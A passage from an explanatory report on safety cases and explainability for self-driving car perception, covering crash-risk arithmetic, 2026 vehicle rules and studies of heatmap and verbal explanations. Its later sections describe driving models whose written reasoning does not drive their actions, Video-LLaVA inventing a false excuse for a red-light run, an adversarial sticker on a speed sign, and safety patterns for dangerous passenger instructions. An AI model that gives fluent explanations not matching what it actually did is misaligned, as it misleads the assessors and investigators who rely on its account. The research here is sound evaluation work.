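When Borg and colleagues tested the whole SMIRK system, it braked in all 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for the simple shapes that stood in for other objects. Like the stop-sign example, the safety case uses no explanations of the detector's outputs as evidence. Borg and colleagues write that SMIRK's models "do not actively explain their outputs", and they rely on a simple IoU score partly because it is easy for an assessor to understand.

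### From missed frames to crashes

Neither case calculates how often perception errors would cause a crash on real roads. Salay and colleagues propose an argument called ISCaP to fill this gap. For each hazard, it multiplies three probabilities:

crash risk = how often the situation arises × how often the detector makes a dangerous series of errors in it × how often such a series leads to a crash

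The developer adds up the results for all hazards and includes an allowance for those the analysis has missed.

Salay and colleagues work through one hazard, a stopped car ahead, for a car with a top speed of 40 km/h and a lidar detector that processes ten frames a second. Using physics and simulation, they found that the most dangerous interruption of braking needs to last only 0.48 seconds, or five frames, to cause a collision. The tracker drops a car only after nine misses in a row, so the detector must miss the stopped car in at least 9 + 5 = 14 frames to cause a collision.

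On public driving data, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames. With a margin for sampling error, Salay and colleagues used 6.7%. The approach to a stopped car lasts at most 55 frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is:

Σ C(55, l) × 0.067ˡ × 0.933⁵⁵⁻ˡ, for l from 14 to 55, ≈ 1.15 in 100,000

Here C(55, l) is the number of ways to choose which l frames the detector misses. For crowded scenes, the miss rate with its margin is 11%, and the chance rises to about 2 in 1,000. Weighting each kind of scene by how common it is gives a combined chance of about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues cautiously assume that every such series causes a crash, and that the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres.

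The final result is an upper limit of 2.2 in 10 million per frame, which allows up to one crash every 5,000 kilometres. Many people drive farther than that in a year. The true rate may be much lower, but a developer could not use this limit to claim acceptable safety.

Crowded scenes account for 89% of the calculated chance of a dangerous series, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them (4.5%) than in ordinary scenes. Their share is high because only 67 frames were crowded, which required a large margin for sampling error. Testing more crowded scenes could therefore lower the limit considerably without any change to the detector.

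Assuming that misses are independent can make the calculated risk too low. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 has a shape that the detector never recognises. The miss rate per frame rises only from 5.2% to 5.3%, well within the margin for error, but the chance of a dangerous series of misses is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the calculated limit. Salay and colleagues suggest separate calculations for typical and unusual cars, but the developer would need to know which cars are unusual for the detector.

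ISCaP also makes a safety case easier to update. When a team retrains the detector, it has to repeat the frame tests but can keep the list of hazards and most of the other estimates. The frame tests count only errors that matter for the hazard, such as missing the car directly ahead, and ignore a missed car parked in a side street.

### What the law requires in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must submit a safety case, which the same site's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes as claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. They must also have an audited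 safety management system, monitor their vehicles in service, and record safety-relevant data. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

The rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to meeting reports on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft sets no single performance threshold. A manufacturer therefore has to choose and justify figures such as the 95% in the stop-sign example. None of these accounts mentions a duty to explain individual perception outputs.

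The forum adopted identical rules under two agreements with different legal effects. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals. The US, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. A UN official quoted in the same report expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027. WAM gave a date about one month after the vote, but the official's date is better supported.

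**European Union.** The EU's vehicle approval system uses UN regulations as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules (European Commission, 2025). Since 2022, the EU has also had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which include an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept and an audit of its safety management. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but for type-approved vehicles it leaves most such duties to vehicle law.

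In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard of a careful and competent human driver and leaves the detailed requirements for authorisation to later regulations. The Act itself does not require anyone to explain a detector's outputs.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator does not approve vehicles before sale. A country that votes for a rule under the 1998 agreement must consider it through its own procedures but doesn't have to adopt it. The UN vote therefore doesn't by itself oblige a US developer to submit a safety case.

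Manufacturers may get more detail on what evidence will be enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists draft guidance on evidence for the UN rules, and a revised version is due at a meeting in September 2026.

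## What explanations can and cannot add to a safety case

The safety arguments in the stop-sign example and the SMIRK case include no explanations of their detectors' outputs. A published safety argument from intensive care does include explanations, so we can use it to examine what they contribute and how much of that would apply to driving.

### The ventilator case

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) built part of a safety case for a neural network that predicts whether a patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Doctors may have to put the breathing tube back urgently if they remove it too early, and the patient may get pneumonia if they leave it in too long. The network uses 25 facts about the patient, such as heart rate, level of sedation and ventilator settings. Its AUROC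 was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, the best of the models simple enough for people to read directly.

One explanation supported a decision about the training data. Some patients had needed the tube again within 48 hours, possibly because doctors had removed it too early, and the network might learn to repeat that mistake. Jia and colleagues trained one network with these patients and another without them. They then picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed, and used influence functions to estimate how each training example had affected the prediction. For a network with a single weight, the calculation is:

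influence on test error = −(test gradient × training gradient) / curvature

The gradients measure how the errors on the test patient and the training patient would change if the weight rose slightly. The curvature measures how sharply the total training error bends around its minimum. Suppose the test gradient is 0.4 and the curvature is 2. A training patient with a gradient of −0.6 has an influence of −(0.4 × −0.6) / 2 = +0.12, so counting that patient more heavily would make the prediction worse. A training patient with a gradient of 0.5 has an influence of −0.10, so counting that patient more heavily would improve the prediction.

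Three of the 15 most harmful training examples came from patients who had needed the tube again, and Jia and colleagues left all such patients out of the final training set. This evidence is weak because it concerns one test patient, and they don't compare the three in 15 with the share of such patients in the training data. Counting how often each network was right, across all patients on whom the networks disagreed, would have been more convincing.

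Jia and colleagues wanted to show that the network used medically sensible information, so they applied DeepLIFT. This method compares the network's output for a patient with its output for a reference patient and divides the difference among the 25 facts. Sedation, the oxygen content of the supplied air, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures mattered most on average, while age, gender and ethnicity hardly mattered. This ranking is plausible because clinicians and a published checklist supported it, but Jia and colleagues report no test of whether it was faithful to the network.

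Jia and colleagues also tested robustness with counterfactual examples, which are altered versions of a patient for whom the network gives the opposite answer. For one 78-year-old woman, the software produced three, and the smallest change involved five of the 25 facts. They conclude that the network is robust for this patient, but the search could have missed a smaller change, such as one involving only two facts. They acknowledge that one patient can't show the whole network is robust, and they mark this claim as incomplete.

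The argument does not develop the claims about data quality and correct software construction. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety", and that approval would often still require clinical trials.

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, give a clearer example of what explanations can add by comparing two networks for the same task, with accuracies of 86.5% and 87.1%. DeepLIFT gave age and gender almost no importance in the first network but considerably more in the second, and the first relied more on facts that clinicians would consider. A regulator who saw only the accuracies would have had no reason to ask about age. The explanation doesn't show whether using age is wrong, and McDermid and colleagues caution that a network that ignores such characteristics can still be biased.

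### From patients to pedestrians

The structure of the ventilator argument works equally well for a detector. Each explanation supports one narrow claim, and the developer justifies the choice of method and states which claims still lack evidence. Jia and colleagues also advise recomputing the explanations whenever the model changes.

The evidence itself is harder to transfer because each of the 25 inputs to the ventilator network has a name and a medical meaning, while the individual pixels in a nuScenes camera frame, which has 1.44 million of them, do not. Someone has to decide that a bright patch on a heatmap means "legs" or "crossing" before anyone can judge whether the detector should be using it. Jia and colleagues recognise this problem with images and suggest concept-based methods such as TCAV.

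Influence functions are also harder to compute for a detector. The full calculation needs a curvature value for every pair of weights, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ values for a large YOLOv8 model with 68 million weights. Engineers have to approximate the calculation, so they would need to check the result by removing the suspected images and retraining the model.

Finally, the ventilator network advises a doctor, who can compare its explanation with the patient and disregard the prediction. Nobody reviews a driverless car's detections before it brakes, so an explanation cannot help a person catch a wrong detection in the same way.

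### Six claims and what an explanation proves about each

Explanations cannot show that a safety case's requirements are complete, because they describe what a detector does, not what it should do. McDermid and colleagues similarly distinguish describing a prediction from justifying it. No heatmap could have shown that Uber's design lacked a requirement to handle pedestrians away from crosswalks. Explanations can still suggest a requirement. If editing tests show that detections depend on zebra crossings, the developer can require that the miss rate be no higher away from them. Whether the requirements are then complete depends on the hazard analysis and on what cars encounter in service.

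**The training data are adequate.** Explanations can reveal a gap in the data, as the editing tests did in the invented case of the leaning pedestrians. To show that no important gap remains, the developer has to compare the data with the operational design domain, mostly by counting. Jia and colleagues suggest summarising a large dataset with prototypes, or typical examples. These may help an assessor understand what the data contain, but they are poorly suited to finding rare conditions because they are chosen to be typical.

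A safety case supports the claim that the detector performs well enough with tests on representative drives, which measure the miss rate. An explanation can't change that result, but it can give reasons to doubt that the result will hold elsewhere. For example, it can reveal that the detector relies on crossings to detect pedestrians, when every pedestrian in the test set is standing on one.

**A known fault has been fixed.** Explanations are most useful for this claim, because it is narrow and the developer has to identify the fault. In the invented case, the main evidence of improvement is that retraining more than halved the misses among leaning pedestrians. The editing tests give reason to think that retraining addressed the cause, so it might also help with leaning people unlike those in the new training images. The detector still misses one in five leaning pedestrians, so the developer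 needs a stated limit on misses before calling the fault fixed.

A heatmap alone may not count as evidence of a cause. Priyadershi and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, examined what several safety standards and guides require of explanations. They interpret ISO/PAS 8800's call for an analysis of cause and effect as requiring evidence from interventions, such as editing tests, rather than associations. They acknowledge that the standards don't prescribe methods and that turning them into testable criteria takes judgement, so an assessor could read the clause less strictly.

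A monitor doesn't need to be explainable to catch dangerous errors early and with few false alarms. Salvi and colleagues built an assurance case that links evidence about their fuzzy-rule monitor to the safety of the whole system, but the monitor caught none of the hazardous misses in its test, and readable rules can't make up for that.

**An incident has been understood.** After an incident, investigators have time to compute explanations and know which frames to examine. Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl and nobody sees it happen. They propose asking whether the car detected her and braked, and whether it stopped and called for help after the impact. They argue that investigators would need a log of the car's actions with an explanation for each. But investigators could answer all of these questions from an ordinary log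 of detections and commands, as they largely did after the Tempe crash.

An explanation becomes useful if the car's log shows that the detector missed a person. Investigators can then edit the recorded frame, for example by removing a parked car, and check whether the detector finds the person. They need the original sensor data and the exact version of the detector that was running in the car, because a retrained version may fail for a different reason or not fail at all.

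### Why many clean maps prove so little

Suppose a heatmap highlights the crossing under a pedestrian. When an engineer edits the crossing out, the detector misses the pedestrian, but it still finds her after a similar edit elsewhere in the image. This one frame is good evidence that the detector can miss a pedestrian when the crossing disappears. Showing that a detector has no such fault is much harder, because the claim covers every pedestrian it will encounter.

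Statistics can put a limit on the fault rate. Suppose engineers inspect 300 independent, randomly chosen detections and find no fault. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate they can't rule out with 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

Up to about 1% of detections could therefore still have the fault. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000 clean results. At 30 seconds per map, reviewing them would take 2,500 hours.

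This calculation assumes that the inspection catches every fault in the sample. If it catches only a share d of them, the limit rises to about 0.0099 / d:

| Share of faults the inspection catches | Highest fault rate after 300 clean results |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 84% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 9.9% |
| 0% | 100% |

In the earlier invented test, the maps caught 84% of the detections that depended on the crossing. They also highlighted the crossing in 30% of the detections that did not depend on it. Even if the detector had no fault, about 90 of the 300 maps would look suspicious, and the engineers would have to edit those images before calling the sample clean. The last row is for an unfaithful method, and no number of its maps can set a limit on the fault rate.

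Engineers can estimate what share of faults an inspection catches by planting some. They could train some versions of the detector to rely on crossings, mix those versions' maps with the others and ask reviewers to pick them out. If the reviewers flag 28 of 40, the estimated share is 70%, and the limit rises to 1.4%. This estimate applies only to the kind of fault planted, because reviewers who are good at spotting a dependence on crossings may still overlook a dependence on bus stops.

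The results in the sample also have to be independent. If the 300 maps show 30 pedestrians in ten frames each, and the fault affects either all of a pedestrian's frames or none, the engineers have only 30 independent results, and the limit is 9.5%.

A sample can contain no members of a rare group. In the invented case, leaning pedestrians made up 0.25% of the pedestrians in the training set. If they are equally rare on the road, a random sample of 300 pedestrians has a 47% chance of including none of them. If the engineers draw their sample from the detector's output, it will contain none of the pedestrians the detector missed.

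Ordinary tests have the same statistical limit. If a detector finds 300 independent pedestrians without a miss, its miss rate may still be 1%. But if the labels are correct, the test lets the developer count every miss in the sample. A heatmap shows only a possible dependence, which may never cause an error. Labelled tests therefore give better evidence that errors are rare for the same number of images. Heatmaps are more useful for deciding which conditions to test next.

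### Explanations that reassure the wrong people

A false explanation could do more harm in a safety case than in debugging. An engineer who relies on one will probably notice when the repair fails, but an assessor who accepts one may approve the car because of it.

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems*, cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani on how explanations can mislead users even when they closely match a model's outputs. One reason is that very different explanations may match equally well. Suppose the rule "the detector finds upright figures" agrees with a detector on 98% of test images, and so does the rule "the detector finds figures on crossings". If the developer shows the assessor only the first rule, the reported 98% is accurate, but the assessor won't learn that the detector may miss people away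 from crossings. The assessor can ask which other rules the developer tried and request images on which the rules disagree.

Atakishiyev and colleagues tested Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about videos, on six short driving scenes. It correctly answered ordinary questions about three of them. For the other three, the researchers chose questions meant to expose weaknesses. In one scene the car was turning right, but they asked why it was turning left, and the model's answer was that the car was avoiding oncoming traffic. In another the car drove through a red light, and the model's explanation was that the light had turned green.

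An investigator who relied on that last answer would conclude that the car had behaved correctly. Video-LLaVA was not driving the car, so it could only guess from the video. The six selected scenes show that a fluent explanation can hide the error it is supposed to explain, but they can't establish how often this happens.

The evidence on whether explanations help people judge a model is mixed. In the dog-photo study by Adebayo and colleagues, explanations made participants who didn't know about the planted cue more cautious, but not enough to reject the faulty classifier. Those participants were not professional safety assessors, who may be more sceptical or have less time for each piece of evidence. McDermid and colleagues warn that explanations create unjustified trust when developers present them as more rigorous or complete than they are. A developer can reduce this risk by submitting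 the faithfulness tests and including failed explanations as well as successful ones.

### Arguing that an explanation is good enough

Ward and Habli propose a way for developers to justify the explanations they use. Their argument pattern is a template for one branch of a safety case, with the top claim that a model is "sufficiently interpretable" in its intended context. The developer first states why anyone needs an explanation, then argues that the method, the context and the format are right for that purpose. Here is how the pattern might apply to the leaning pedestrians:

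| Part of the argument | What the developer has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type of method | It answers the question behind the claim | The maps show what raised or lowered the score of missed pedestrians |
| Faithfulness | It matches what the detector computes | Editing out the tail lights changes the score in the direction the map indicates |
| Time | The explanation is available when people need it | Engineers compute the maps before release and after each retraining |
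| Setting | People can use it where they make the decision | The assessor can open the images and run the same detector |
| Audience | It reaches the right people | The assessor took no part in developing the detector |
| Format | Those people can understand it | The report gives the number of misses before and after each edit |

Ward and Habli use the example of a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One network turns a scan into a map of the tissues in the eye, and a second network uses this map to suggest a diagnosis. Clinicians can inspect the map, which resembles a step in their own work. Ward and Habli consider the map a faithful explanation by definition because it is part of the system. Each network remains a black box, so a clinician can see that the first network has marked the wrong tissue but not why.

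A self-driving car's list of objects can serve the same purpose, because it lets an engineer check perception separately from planning. But if the planner also receives other data, as Autoware's does with lidar points, the list is only part of its input.

The pattern doesn't specify how faithful an explanation must be, so the developer has to set and defend a minimum. Meeting the pattern also doesn't show that the car is safe. A detector that misses half of all leaning pedestrians could satisfy every row of the table if its developer explained the misses well. An assessor therefore needs this branch only where another claim in the safety case relies on an explanation.

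### How large a role should explanations have?

Some researchers would make explanations a condition for approval. Markus Borg argues for this in "Explainability First!", a contribution to *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019). In conventional safety work, engineers trace each safety requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For a requirement to detect pedestrians, the trace ends in a neural network. Borg asks whether it should continue to the network's design, its weights or even individual training images, and concludes that developers must find ways to explain why such systems are safe before anyone can certify them.

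This argument is convincing if "explain" means giving a reasoned case for safety, but it doesn't follow that developers must explain individual outputs. Borg's later work supports this narrower reading. He and his colleagues completed the SMIRK safety case by tracing requirements to data, training and test results, without explaining individual outputs.

McDermid and colleagues argue that explanations may become more important because testing of neural networks is unlikely to become as rigorous as testing of conventional software. Self-driving cars also take over decisions from people, and showing how a car makes those decisions is one way to gain confidence in them. But explanations can't necessarily fill a large gap left by testing. Both cover only a sample of the situations a car may face, and an explanation may not accurately reflect how the network reached its output.

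The argument is stronger for networks that plan a path directly from sensor data. Without a list of objects, an engineer who sees a bad path can't easily tell whether the network failed to detect a pedestrian or misestimated her speed. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that explanations in such cars could, among other uses, help passengers decide when to intervene, help find faults after a trip and expose weaknesses to attack. In one of their examples, researchers put a small sticker on a 35 mph sign and a Tesla read it as 85. If the car had announced "speed limit 85, accelerating", a passenger might have stopped it.

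That benefit comes from showing the speed limit the car had detected, which an ordinary display could also do. It also requires an attentive passenger with the means and time to intervene. McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations given during the drive would be useful to drivers in practice. Ward and Habli similarly suggest that a self-driving car may need to provide explanations only after an incident.

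A more radical objection is that developers shouldn't use black boxes for critical decisions at all. Jia and colleagues discuss Cynthia Rudin's argument that explanations computed afterwards must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one could replace the model. Rudin recommends models that people can read directly. In the ventilator case, that would have meant more errors. The network, with an AUROC of 0.923, put about 8% of pairs of patients in the wrong order, compared with 17% for logistic regression, and Jia and colleagues chose it for its performance. A driving company would face the same choice only if it had a readable detector that performed nearly as well.

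### Driving models that give their reasons in words

Some newer driving systems use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and text as input and produce a path and a written comment. A passenger can tell such a car to overtake or turn, which creates a new hazard because the instruction may be dangerous.

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) developed two argument patterns for this hazard, one for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. They applied both to SimLingo, a camera-based system that drives in a simulator. To fill in the patterns, they worked out what would happen if the car obeyed a dangerous instruction in each of nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. They also extended the usual hazard analysis to include safe instructions,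 because a car that refused every instruction would never reach its destination.

The verbal explanations play only a small part. Yu and colleagues list five functions of SimLingo, one of which is to provide commentary based on the current driving scene. A comment that fits the scene meets that description even if it had nothing to do with the car's action. The two patterns concern instructions, and Yu and colleagues leave patterns for explainability to future work.

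A developer can test how a car responds to instructions without trusting the car's explanations. If a passenger tells the car to reverse while a pedestrian is behind it, the developer can check whether the car moves. A reply such as "I can't do that, someone is behind us" is not evidence of safety if the car reverses anyway.

Recent experiments give developers good reason not to rely on the commentary. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) found that removing the written reasoning from driving models barely affected their planning scores, while removing information about the car's own motion and its route lowered the scores sharply. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested two models, AlpaMayo-1.5 and OpenREAD, more directly and calls the written reasoning "functionally decorative". The researchers inserted contradictory reasons for the same scene, calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration.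 The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either camera images or a record of the car's recent motion. Without images, the inserted reasons had a small effect on OpenREAD and no measurable effect on AlpaMayo-1.5.

These results don't cover SimLingo, and other designs may connect words and actions more closely. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) recommends testing whether the reasoning affects how the car drives. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) proposes two such tests. One measures how the path changes when the meaning of the reasoning changes. The other removes an object that the reasoning singled out and measures how both the reasoning and the path change.

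A developer who wants to use the commentary as evidence would have to pass tests like these. But if the written reason does control the car's path, a mistaken sentence such as "the road is clear" could make the car accelerate towards a pedestrian visible to its camera. The safety case would then have to show that such sentences are rare, or that the car brakes for the pedestrian regardless of the commentary.
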